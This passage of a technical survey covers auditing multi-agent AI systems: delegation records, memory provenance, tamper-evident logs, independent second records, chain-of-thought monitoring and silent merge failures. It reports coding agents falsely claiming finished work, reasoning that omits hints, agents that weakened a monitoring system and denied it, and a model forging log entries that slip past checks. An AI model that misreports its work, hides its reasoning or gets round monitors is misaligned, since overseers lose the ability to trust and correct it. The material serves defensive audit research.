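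Kasselman and colleagues set out a minimum audit record that contains the agent's verified identifier, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action and the decision on it, a time, and an identifier that connects related events. It also includes any risk assessment behind the decision and any later withdrawal of access. In the canary case, this record would show which agent acted and for whom, and its timestamps would help establish the order of events. It would not include the image that B read, and it need not include the result of the requested action, so a team still needs the traces for both.

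*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that existing audit systems capture isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation or the user's intent. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF session on the problem.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it announced an initiative on agent standards, with agent security and identity among its research priorities (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*). The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) asked companies basic questions, such as which details an agent's identity must include and whether they should be fixed or change with the task. NIST received more than 600 responses. In October,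 *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (NIST, 2026) set out ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and should leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten. The listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still describes the demonstration project as planned, and the practical guide will come after it.

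Companies have moved faster on payments, where disputed purchases cost money. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists protocols from Google, from Visa, and from OpenAI and Stripe jointly. In Google's protocol, the user authorizes a transaction with a signed mandate tied to its contents, and the protocol returns a receipt. For ordinary consumer accounts, NIST says that a business may be unable to tell an agent from its user, and that work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity is at an early stage.

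### Memories and summaries without an author

Even when every outside call carries the right names, a system can lose track of which agent wrote what internally. Agents often share a memory, a store of notes that any of them can search later. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) calls it provenance collapse when nobody can trace a retrieved memory to its origin. For example, an agent might find the note "geo runs on the correct image" with no writer, source or date. It cannot tell whether B wrote the note before the repair or A wrote it afterward.

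The remedy is to store those details with every entry. Margalit and colleagues did this in their memory service, MemClaw, which also records how each entry was derived and changed. When an agent signs in with its own credential, the service looks up the agent's name, attaches it to the request and discards any name the agent supplied, so the agent cannot write under another's name. If the agent instead uses a key that covers the whole customer account, the service has no agent name to attach.

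A test of the records used 50 chains of four entries. Each chain recorded an incident as an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check, with each entry after the first pointing to the one before it. The test program worked back from the last entry to the first and recovered all 50 chains with the correct writer at every step. Earlier runs had lost some chains because the service rejected writes above ten per second, and a chain stopped at its first rejected entry.

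This is good evidence that the storage preserves authorship, but the test program supplied the links between entries. Real agents may omit a link or point to the wrong entry. MemClaw can also reassign an entry to another agent, which changes the field the test used to check who wrote it. Unless the history keeps the earlier name, an investigator could attribute the old owner's note to the new owner. There is little other evidence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding et al., 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing it.

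A summary can also hide which agent made a claim. Suppose the Web Research Agent reports that a competitor cut its prices in March, and the Data Analysis Agent reports that sales fell in April. The Research Director combines these into "the competitor's price cut reduced our sales", which neither sub-agent wrote. If the system saves that sentence as a finding of the research team, a later reader may take it for the result of the database analysis. The system should record the Director as the summary's author, keep both reports as separate entries, and link each fact to the report it came from. The causal claim would have no such link, so a reader could see that the Director had added it.

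### Commits under a human's name

Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, stores an author with each commit, or saved set of changes. It takes the name from a setting on the computer and does not check it. If an agent works on Dana's computer with her settings, its commits list Dana as the author. Replacing her name with the agent's would remove the record of whom the agent was working for, which someone may also need to know.

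*Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026) presents a template for project wikis that people and coding agents maintain together. Every log entry must begin with a line naming both the person and the agent, such as "by: Dana via Claude Code". The agent has to copy the person's name from Git's settings and may not make one up. Each entry also gets its own commit, so Git's history shows when it was added and under which account.

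The evidence for this remedy is limited. Moreira and Sweet studied three projects in use and described a fourth, the one with several agents, only as a design. They read the wikis and their histories but did not measure how often the author lines were right. In a project with two human authors, a later audit cut the claimed results of two experiments from 20 out of 20 answers to 14 and 12, and a fix then raised both to 18. The wiki preserved this sequence, but that does not test whether an author line names the right agent. A line that gives only a product name also cannot distinguish between two Claude Code sessions that Dana ran on the same afternoon. Adding the instance and run identifiers would distinguish them, and a signature could protect the line from forgery.

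### When several agents revise one text

Suppose three coding agents work in turn on a function that charges a customer's card. The first writes it to retry failed payments. The second adds a check that stops the retries if the payment has already gone through. The third rewrites the function in the project's usual style and removes the check, which it judges redundant. Dana reviews and accepts the result, and some customers pay twice.

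Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line. Here it would attribute the whole function to the third agent, including the retries that the first agent introduced. The second agent would not appear, because none of its lines survive. The command also would not show the removal, because it covers only lines that are still in the file. The earlier versions remain in Git's history unless the team squashed the three commits into one when it accepted the patch, as many teams do to keep the history short.

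"The author" has a different answer depending on why someone asks.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who introduced the retries? | The first agent |
| Who wrote the current wording? | The third agent |
| Who removed the check? | The third agent |
| Who accepted the patch? | Dana |

A single author field can hold only one of these answers. A list of contributors is more complete, but it doesn't show which agent added the check and which removed it. It is better to keep every version and record which agent made it, which version that agent started from and what instructions the agent was following. An investigator can then compare neighboring versions and attribute each addition or deletion to the agent that made it. MemClaw's history of changes is meant to support something similar, but every entry in the experiment by Margalit and colleagues had a single writer, so the experiment did not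 test joint authorship.

Version histories also don't show which agent suggested an edit. If a reviewing agent had told the third agent to delete the check, the history would name only the third agent. An investigator could find the reviewer's instruction only if the trace had stored the third agent's inputs.

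## Checking that the record is complete and true

Names, versions and instructions in a log help an investigator only if the log is reliable. Someone may have altered an entry after the software wrote it, or entries may be missing. An agent's statement about what it did, or why, may also be false, even if the log preserves it word for word. These problems need different remedies, and a log protected against one can still have the others.

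### Hash chains

The usual protection against alteration is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a system for checking agents' permissions, gives a typical design. Each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the software computes from the other two values and the row's contents.

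The table shows a chain of four entries from the canary case, with invented four-character hashes (real ones usually have 64 characters). The last column shows the hashes after someone changes "faulty" to "correct" in entry 2 and recomputes the rest of the chain.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lists the deployments | 0000 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
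| 2 | B reads geo's image: faulty | 7c1e | a94b | 53c7 |
| 3 | B creates geo-canary on the faulty image | a94b | 2f60 | 91de |
| 4 | A restores geo's correct image | 2f60 | d815 | 06fa |

The edit would shift the blame to B, which would appear to have read the right image and copied it wrongly. If the editor changes only the wording, a checking program recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 53c7, which doesn't match the a94b in the log. If the editor replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still gives a94b as the previous hash. But an editor with access to the whole log can also update the hashes in entries 3 and 4, and the forged chain then passes every internal check.

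The only remaining sign of the edit is that the chain now ends in 06fa instead of d815. An outsider who received d815 before the edit can show that the log has changed, but not which entry changed or what it originally contained. Without an outside copy of d815, nobody can detect the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that when an operator runs an append-only log, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

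The outside holder can be a customer, an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log, and doesn't need to see the entries. The operator should send the holder the latest hash often, because an insider can still rewrite any entry added since the last hash was sent.

### Merkle trees

To check entry 2 against d815, an auditor needs every later link in the chain. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only a few hashes to check one entry. The software hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains.

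```
            root
          /      \
       h12        h34
      /   \      /   \
    h1     h2  h3     h4
```

Here h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. Editing entry 2 changes h2, h12 and the root, but not h1, h3, h4 or h34. An auditor who holds the root can verify entry 2 if the operator supplies the entry, h1 and h34. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with h1 and then with h34, and compares the final hash with the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this proof. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed in 2009 that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 KB.

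A tree also lets an operator prove that entries have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. Suppose an auditor saved the root, h12, when the log had two entries. When the log has four, the operator supplies h34, and the auditor checks that h12 and h34 combine to give the new root. The check fails if anyone has changed entry 2 in the meantime. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, works this way at the scale of the internet. Auditors also have to compare roots with one another, because an operator could otherwise show each of them a different log.

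### Signatures

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash does not show who produced an entry. To show this, the signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature for the entry. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. This prevents outsiders from forging entries, but the operator holds the key and can sign a rewritten chain. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, therefore adds a timestamp from a trusted service. The timestamp shows that the sealed record existed by a certain time, so the operator can't backdate a replacement.

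None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then made the software around the model write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A signature would have verified too, because the software would have signed whatever it wrote.

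Even this limited protection is rare. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a second model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Wang and colleagues also found that research on agent traces includes little work on protecting them from tampering.

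### Missing entries

Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. If a log goes from entry 41 to entry 43, entry 42 is missing. If the last three entries are missing, the remaining numbers have no gap, so the outside holder of the latest hash should also keep the latest number. Sequence numbers can't reveal an action that the software never logged, because it never received a number. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents that guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but the paper explicitly excludes from its goals ensuring that every event reaches the recorder.

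Records can lose events without any bad intent. SWE-agent, the software-repair agent in TraceElephant, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. An investigator reading one of these logs would see no sign of a gap. Of 365 unaltered records from five coding agents, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

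Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether each record was authentic.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

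Gemini caught the most changes, but only by distrusting two in five of the authentic records as well.

Zhao proves that no way of reading the log can solve the problem of omissions. Suppose an agent sent two emails with approval and logged both. If it had also sent a third email without approval and not logged it, the log would be identical. Therefore, no rule that reads only the log can correctly certify that every email had approval.

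### A second record

The remedy is a record kept by a component that the agent and its software cannot change. Dai and colleagues recorded activity at two points that an agent cannot avoid. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, while a separate logger recorded the programs started and the files changed. A network restriction made the proxy the only outbound network route, and the agents' software had no permission to write to the logger's record. This separation matters in practice. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring and that one had wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

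A program then compares the two records in both directions. Anything that appears only in the second record was omitted from the agent's log. Anything that appears only in the agent's log was invented or rewritten, unless it is text that the software normally adds. The program needs a list of such text so that it can exempt it.

In the fairest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The exemptions mattered in an earlier test, where the method caught 109 of 115 alterations but, with only the exemptions chosen in advance, also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Exemptions written after the researchers had seen the records reduced those false alarms to one.

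The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add one false passage to each of 50 records without being detected. It succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line fix let each sentence in the second record account for only one sentence in the agent's log, and this stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from another agent, cline.

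A log of model traffic alone is not enough. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's log, so the proxy also recorded the false result. The log of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it included the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. This evidence covers coding tasks of at most seven minutes with a single honest operator. An operator who controls both records could falsify both. The provider's stored copy of the model traffic offers a further check on the proxy's record, and in 84 runs the two matched on all 708 calls.

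### Reconciliation with outside systems

Most organizations already have some independent records, because the mail servers, databases and clusters that agents use keep their own logs. To reconcile one of these with the agents' log, an investigator lists every action of one type in both logs for the same period, matches them by a shared identifier, and looks into any that appear in only one log.

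In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's log can't show which of these happened unless it also identifies the program that sent the email, so reconciling the two logs works much better when each agent has its own account. Nian and colleagues would call this a problem of action coverage, which is whether an action appears in the record at all.

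An event may have happened even if no record of it survives. Zhao describes another email with no approval in any surviving log, but the authorization server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. So nobody can decide whether the email broke the rule, and the lost log is a separate fault. Violations are generally easier to prove than compliance. One email with no logged approval refutes the claim that every email had approval, provided that the log of approvals is complete, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no email could have avoided the gateway.

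*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue receipts for the requests they receive from an agent. The agent cannot forge these receipts, but its owner may not notice if one is missing. The owner can download the whole log of receipts instead of asking the log's operator for a selection, or have the services send receipts to several independent logs, so that hiding one would require all the logs' operators to collude.

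### False reports of finished work

Coding agents usually end a task with a summary of what they did, and developers often rely on it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the logs of tool calls in a public collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers. On average, a summary covered about one action in eleven. These omissions are partly unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median summary contained four claims.

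False claims are more serious. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files without running them. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but the log showed only commands that looked up existing information. The researchers took a sample of 99 claims that simple text matching could not connect to an action, checked them by hand, and found no supporting action for 63. Because of how the sample was chosen, the share for all claims could be quite different.

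The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than the work (a correlation of 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not attribute this to an intent to mislead. A developer who compares summaries with plans will therefore find some of the closest matches in sessions where both are wrong about the work.

The remedy is to match every claim with the tool call behind it. For "all tests pass", that means finding the test command and its exit code. Using a language model for this check is risky because the one in this study accepted 66 of the 99 claims, while the human check accepted 36. The same caution applies to an agent's claims about what it has read.

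### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If this text reflected what drove the action, an investigator could read it to learn why the model acted. Researchers usually test whether it does by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favors it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

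In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1 with a different set of cues, and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the result depends heavily on the test.

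Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. The scoring is also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Agents get much of their information from tools rather than from the user, and their reasoning text is less reliable about how they use it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for their views on questions such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's own leanings, with identical wording, in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Among answers that matched those leanings, the researchers counted how often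 the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the evidence came from a tool. The two sources also differed in how often answers followed the user's leanings without any such statement. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four.

### When reasoning text helps

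According to Young's summary, researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that reasoning text can help people detect dangerous behavior even if it doesn't perfectly match a model's computation. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives the best evidence for this view. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, argued that the hints in earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems and turned many of the hints into puzzles that the models could solve only by working through them in text.

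In 21,272 runs with such puzzles, METR found only three in which a model may have both hidden its steps and failed to mention the hint. A second model then judged whether the first had used a hint. It saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the hint. Across easy and hard hints, it detected 99.3% of the cases of hint use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a hint.

The results from Gema and colleagues are much less encouraging. A monitor based on GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73 at detecting tailored answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Also showing it the reasoning improved the score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence came from the user, and had no detectable effect when it came from a tool. The difference from METR's result makes sense if models mainly write down what they need to work out, since solving a puzzle takes written steps and leaning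 toward someone's opinion does not. An investigator can therefore expect to learn more from an agent's reasoning about a complicated plan than from its reasoning about why it favored one of two similar options.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a text that fails the hint test by omitting the hint may be incomplete rather than false, since any short account of a model's computation leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the test were faithful by other measures. This is a fair objection to calling the models deceptive, but it matters less to an investigator, who is misled if the text omits the cause.

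A better check is to replay the step with the suspected cause changed. For example, an investigator could restore B's context, replace the faulty image with the repaired one, and see which image B uses for the canary. Because a model's output varies, this takes several runs with each version. It also requires the exact inputs, and the investigator has to suspect the right item first.

Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning text in just 670 of their 5,851 sessions, with a median length of 40 characters, which they consider a sign of summarizing. The rates in the hint studies of open-weight models come from full reasoning text and may not hold for summaries. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of final answers, so shorter accounts can omit the sentence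 an investigator needs. A trace should therefore label its reasoning text as full or summarized. Future models may leave even less to record, because some experimental designs reason in internal numerical states instead of words, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns.

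## How automatic merging hides errors in shared files and data

A log can accurately record every write by two agents, in order, without showing that one write destroyed the other. Files and databases usually settle such conflicts by a fixed rule, and often neither agent finds out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Position*. Two agents read the same version of a file called `utils.py`. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and each saves the whole file. The agent that saves second overwrites the other's change with the old text. This is a lost update, a change that another agent overwrote without having seen it. Agents are prone to lost updates because a model may spend minutes reasoning between reading a file and saving it.

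The table compares five common ways of combining changes.

| Rule | What it guarantees | What it can discard | What it leaves for an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | All copies end with one value | The whole of the other write | Usually nothing |
| Line-based merge | Changes to separate lines survive, and overlapping changes stop the merge | No text, but possibly the effect of a change | Both versions, unless someone squashes the history |
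| Conflict-free data type | Copies that received the same changes match | Anything from nothing to a whole write, depending on the type | Identifiers for each change |
| Reducer function | The software applies the same function every time | Whatever the function drops | The combined value, and earlier values if the software saves them |
| Merge by a model | Nothing | Anything | The model's inputs and output, if the trace stores them |

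### Last writer wins

Under last-writer-wins, a database keeps the value with the newest timestamp and drops the others. If two timestamps are equal, ScyllaDB keeps the value that comes later in alphabetical order, according to Jepsen, a project that tests databases. The newest timestamp may not belong to the latest update, because the clocks on different servers drift apart. In an example for the Riak database, servers are up to 30 seconds out of step, so the later of two updates could be dropped (Riak, 2013).

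In 2013, the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, who writes as Aphyr, measured how much data this rule loses. His program sent Riak 2,000 writes, each of which added a number to one shared list. Riak acknowledged all of them, but the final list contained only 566 numbers. The rest were lost without any fault in the system, because clients had read the same list, added different numbers and sent back their own versions, and Riak had kept whichever version had the higher timestamp. A lock that let only one client write at a time solved the problem until he cut the network between the servers. In a second set of tests, he found that Cassandra also lost writes despite a lock.

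| Test | Acknowledged writes | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Riak, last writer wins | 2,000 | 1,434 |
| Riak, last writer wins with a lock, network cut | 1,985 | 1,815 |
| Riak, combining both versions as sets, network cut | 1,948 | 0 |
| Cassandra, last writer wins with a lock | 1,009 | 285 |
| Cassandra, adding to a set | 2,000 | 0 |

These figures come from a test of old software in which many clients changed the same item. Kyle Kingsbury (2018) wrote on a mailing list that Cassandra's developers had fixed some, and perhaps all, of the faults he had reported, but that any last-writer-wins system would still allow lost updates.

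The rule can also produce a row that no single client wrote, so an investigator can't correctly attribute it to one. Cassandra applies the rule to each cell of a row separately, so if one client writes 1 and -1, and another writes 2 and -2 with the same timestamp, the row can end up as 2 and -1. In one of Aphyr's runs, about 1 row in 200 was mixed in this way because some part of the software was rounding timestamps to the millisecond.

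Some databases keep the losing write. CouchDB, a document database, also picks a winner by rule when two servers have changed the same document separately, so every server shows the same version. But it keeps the losing version and returns it to any program that requests conflicts. An ordinary read returns only the winner, with no sign of a conflict, so an agent will miss the other version unless its software looks for it. Riak can be set to return both versions and leave the program to combine them. According to Aphyr, the company behind Riak made last-writer-wins the default after customers complained that handling several versions was too complicated.

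### Merging by line

Git merges two versions of a file by comparing each with their last common ancestor. If the agents changed different parts, Git keeps both sets of changes, so it would have saved both edits to `utils.py`. If they changed the same lines, Git stops until someone chooses between them. An ordinary merge also leaves both earlier versions in the history.

Git doesn't check whether the combined text works. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads `utils.py` and writes a new file that calls its function `f_A`, while a second agent renames that function to `func_A`. The agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, and the new file calls a function that no longer exists. The same limit applies outside code. Lyu and colleagues found that giving each agent its own copy of the shared state and merging the copies afterward offers only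 weak protection, which would not have prevented the faulty canary.

Separate copies are still better than a shared folder. Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a system for coding agents. Agents with their own working copies and a check at each merge scored 63.3%, while agents that shared one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% of a single agent.

### Conflict-free data types

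A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure that several programs can change at once without a lock. Its merge function gives the same result regardless of the order in which changes arrive, how they are grouped, or whether some arrive twice. For example, if one agent adds "red" to a set that only grows and another adds "blue", every copy ends up with both.

*AgentRoom* (2026), which presents a shared workspace for coding agents, states the guarantee exactly: any two copies that have received the same operations hold the same state. That state can still be wrong, and it can also be missing changes. For example, Aphyr points out that last-writer-wins is a CRDT, even though it destroys information.

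CRDTs for text attach an identifier to each insertion and use the identifiers to put insertions in a fixed order. Two insertions at the same place both survive, but they may interleave. The identifiers also show which editing session added a piece of text, so a reviewer can attribute the text to an agent if the software recorded which agent used that session.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested how far code can be from correct even when all copies of it agree. Agents built six small web interfaces, such as a tic-tac-toe game, in a shared document. One agent wrote an outline with gaps, and up to five others claimed the gaps and filled them. The agents worked in parallel in half of the 600 runs and in sequence in the other half. The copies converged every time, with no merge failures.

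Pugachev then inspected 60 runs by hand and estimated that 5–10% (three to six runs) contained semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same name, mismatched types or references to nonexistent items. However, the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average less than 20%. Sequential runs could explain only part of the gap, because even if they made up half of the sample and contained no conflicts, the overall rate would be at least 10%, and higher if any of the parallel runs involved complex tasks. The study therefore shows that semantic conflicts can occur without merge failures, but it does not establish how often they do.

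It also doesn't show that parallel work made the code worse in this respect. Parallel runs had fewer compiler errors per 1,000 characters than sequential runs on five of the six tasks. A compiler reports duplicate names and mismatched types, so anyone who built the program would immediately find many conflicts of this sort.

### Reducers and merges by a model

A reducer is a function that combines a new value with the one already in shared state. In LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, developers can choose a reducer for each field. When two agents write to the same field, a reducer that appends to a list keeps both agents' findings. A reducer that combines sets of named values may keep only one agent's value if both agents used the same name. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application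 from ByteDance, and verified that a reducer prevents it. The combined value doesn't show which agent contributed what unless developers include the agent's name in every entry.

Frameworks also combine the results of tool calls that run in parallel. Khan tested this with five steps for setting up a database, the last of which sent live traffic to it. Models sometimes requested several steps at once. LangGraph started these together and listed the results in the order of the requests, even when the steps had finished in a different order. In 24 of 33 such turns, the steps took effect out of order, and the program could send traffic to a database it had not yet created. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in real systems. But all 33 transcripts showed the requested order, so an investigator would need to know when each step took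 effect.

A language model can merge changes according to their meaning. If one agent renames a function, the model might update another agent's call to it, which Git cannot do. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Codex and one of its sub-agents each rebuilt a game called Halite. Codex combined the sub-agent's maps with its own handling of the game's protocol, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. Without sub-agents, Codex produced a program that did not build.

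A model merging changes may drop any of them, and the same inputs can produce different merges on different runs. If a change is missing from the result, an investigator with the full trace can see that the model received it, but not whether the model rejected or overlooked it.

### The Django test fixture

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; published online October 2026) gives an example in which the tests missed the error. The task is to remove an outdated argument, `providing_args`, from `Signal`, a class in the web framework Django that lets one part of a program notify others. A supervisor agent splits the work between four workers, T0 to T3. T0 changes the definition of `Signal`. T1, T2 and T3 then update the tests and the code that uses `Signal`, working in parallel on separate parts of the codebase. The plan assumes that these three never write to the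 same file.

T1 and T2 nevertheless both edit `tests/dispatch/tests.py`, which contains a shared fixture, the setup a test needs before it can check anything. When a merge step combines the two versions, one worker's fixture replaces the other's, so the other's setup never runs. The tests still pass, but they either use the wrong fixture or don't cover what the worker meant to test.

This can happen even if the merge keeps every line. Suppose T1 and T2 had each added a helper function with the same name, in different places:

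```
def make_signal():                     # added by T1
    return Signal(use_caching=True)

def make_signal():                     # added by T2
    return Signal()
```

Python uses the later definition and gives no warning, so T1's tests would receive a signal without caching. A test that checks only whether the signal arrives would pass either way, and nobody would have tested the cached version. An investigator could recover both originals if the workers had committed their changes separately, but nobody would have a reason to look while the tests were passing.

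The same plan also causes an error that the tests do catch. T2's debugging code reads the `providing_args` attribute, which T0 has deleted. Every worker completes its task successfully, but the final test suite fails when it runs the debugging code. The tests could expose this error because it was in the program, but they missed the fixture error because the merge had changed the tests themselves.

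Mraz and colleagues also gave the task to real agents, using a plan written by a person. The agents succeeded without errors when they worked in sequence. When they worked in parallel in the planned order, they took about 40% less time but caused overwrites and stale reads. Mraz and colleagues don't report how often tests passed on a wrong fixture, so the example shows that this can happen but not how likely it is.

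### Testing the argument

The case against silent merging can be set out in four steps:

1. The losing change disappears, or survives only where nobody looks.
2. Every agent reports success.
3. Later work builds on the merged result.
4. The final test passes anyway.

The merge rule determines whether the losing change disappears. Last-writer-wins normally destroys it, and *S-Bus* (2026) reports silent overwrites in all 20 trials with four agents writing to one key. Git and CouchDB keep the losing version, so anyone who suspects a conflict can still compare the two versions.

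We should expect agents to report success, because each agent's own write succeeded. Riak acknowledged the 1,434 writes that it lost. But agents sometimes notice a conflict. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, Codex was translating the Clipper library into another programming language when a sub-agent replaced two files that the main agent had already written and built. The main agent noticed and reconciled the two designs before delivering the program.

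The evidence that later work builds on a bad result comes from individual cases. In another run, two Claude Code sub-agents both kept their test files at `/tmp/t1`. One replaced the other's files, and the other unknowingly continued with the wrong ones. Such an error does no further harm if nobody uses the damaged files again, but agents often reread shared files as they work.

The final test is the least predictable step. The Clipper program passed its official test after the overwrite because the main agent had repaired the damage. The Django tests passed when they should have failed, and the test results alone would not reveal the difference. Li and colleagues also recorded seven cases in which agents merged changes after checking the work, so the check did not cover the final version. However, an ordinary test that runs the affected code would catch the missing function `f_A`, just as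 the Django tests caught the deleted attribute. The danger is therefore real, but the argument doesn't show that most conflicts stay hidden. Whether they do depends on how well the tests cover the affected work and whether the merge has altered the tests.

### How common these failures are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems, based on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Common failures included repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task was finished (12.4%) and disregarding its requirements (11.8%). MAST also has a category for misalignment between agents. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists restarted conversations, withheld information and ignored input from other agents in this category, but neither these nor the common failures above are overwrites.

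Yang and colleagues nevertheless count the whole category (36.9% by their estimate) as concurrency failures. This overstates the support for their thesis, because an agent that ignores a message it has received has a different problem from one that never saw a change, and locks or version checks wouldn't fix that problem. Khan argues instead that concurrency failures are largely absent from such classifications because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state.

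Khan's experiment supports that explanation. It used AutoGen, another agent framework, in six scenarios based on public examples. Stale reads occurred in 90 of 100 runs of the scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 runs of the scenarios without shared state. The 90% rate is specific to one arrangement of a planner, an executor and a monitor, but the contrast suggests that how often these failures occur depends heavily on how much the agents share.

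The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues has better evidence on coding. They gave 354 tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with sub-agents on and off, for 2,124 runs. Annotators read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents on and found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them.

| Problem | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | 267 | 33.2% |
| Managing sub-agents after they start | 233 | 29.0% |
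| Dividing up the work | 229 | 28.5% |
| Passing on context | 75 | 9.3% |

Of the 267 shared-state problems, 213 were concurrent writes, including 120 overwrites of a deliverable. In the other 54, agents contaminated a shared environment, as with `/tmp/t1`. Concurrent writes made up 62.9% of problems found in Codex's runs.

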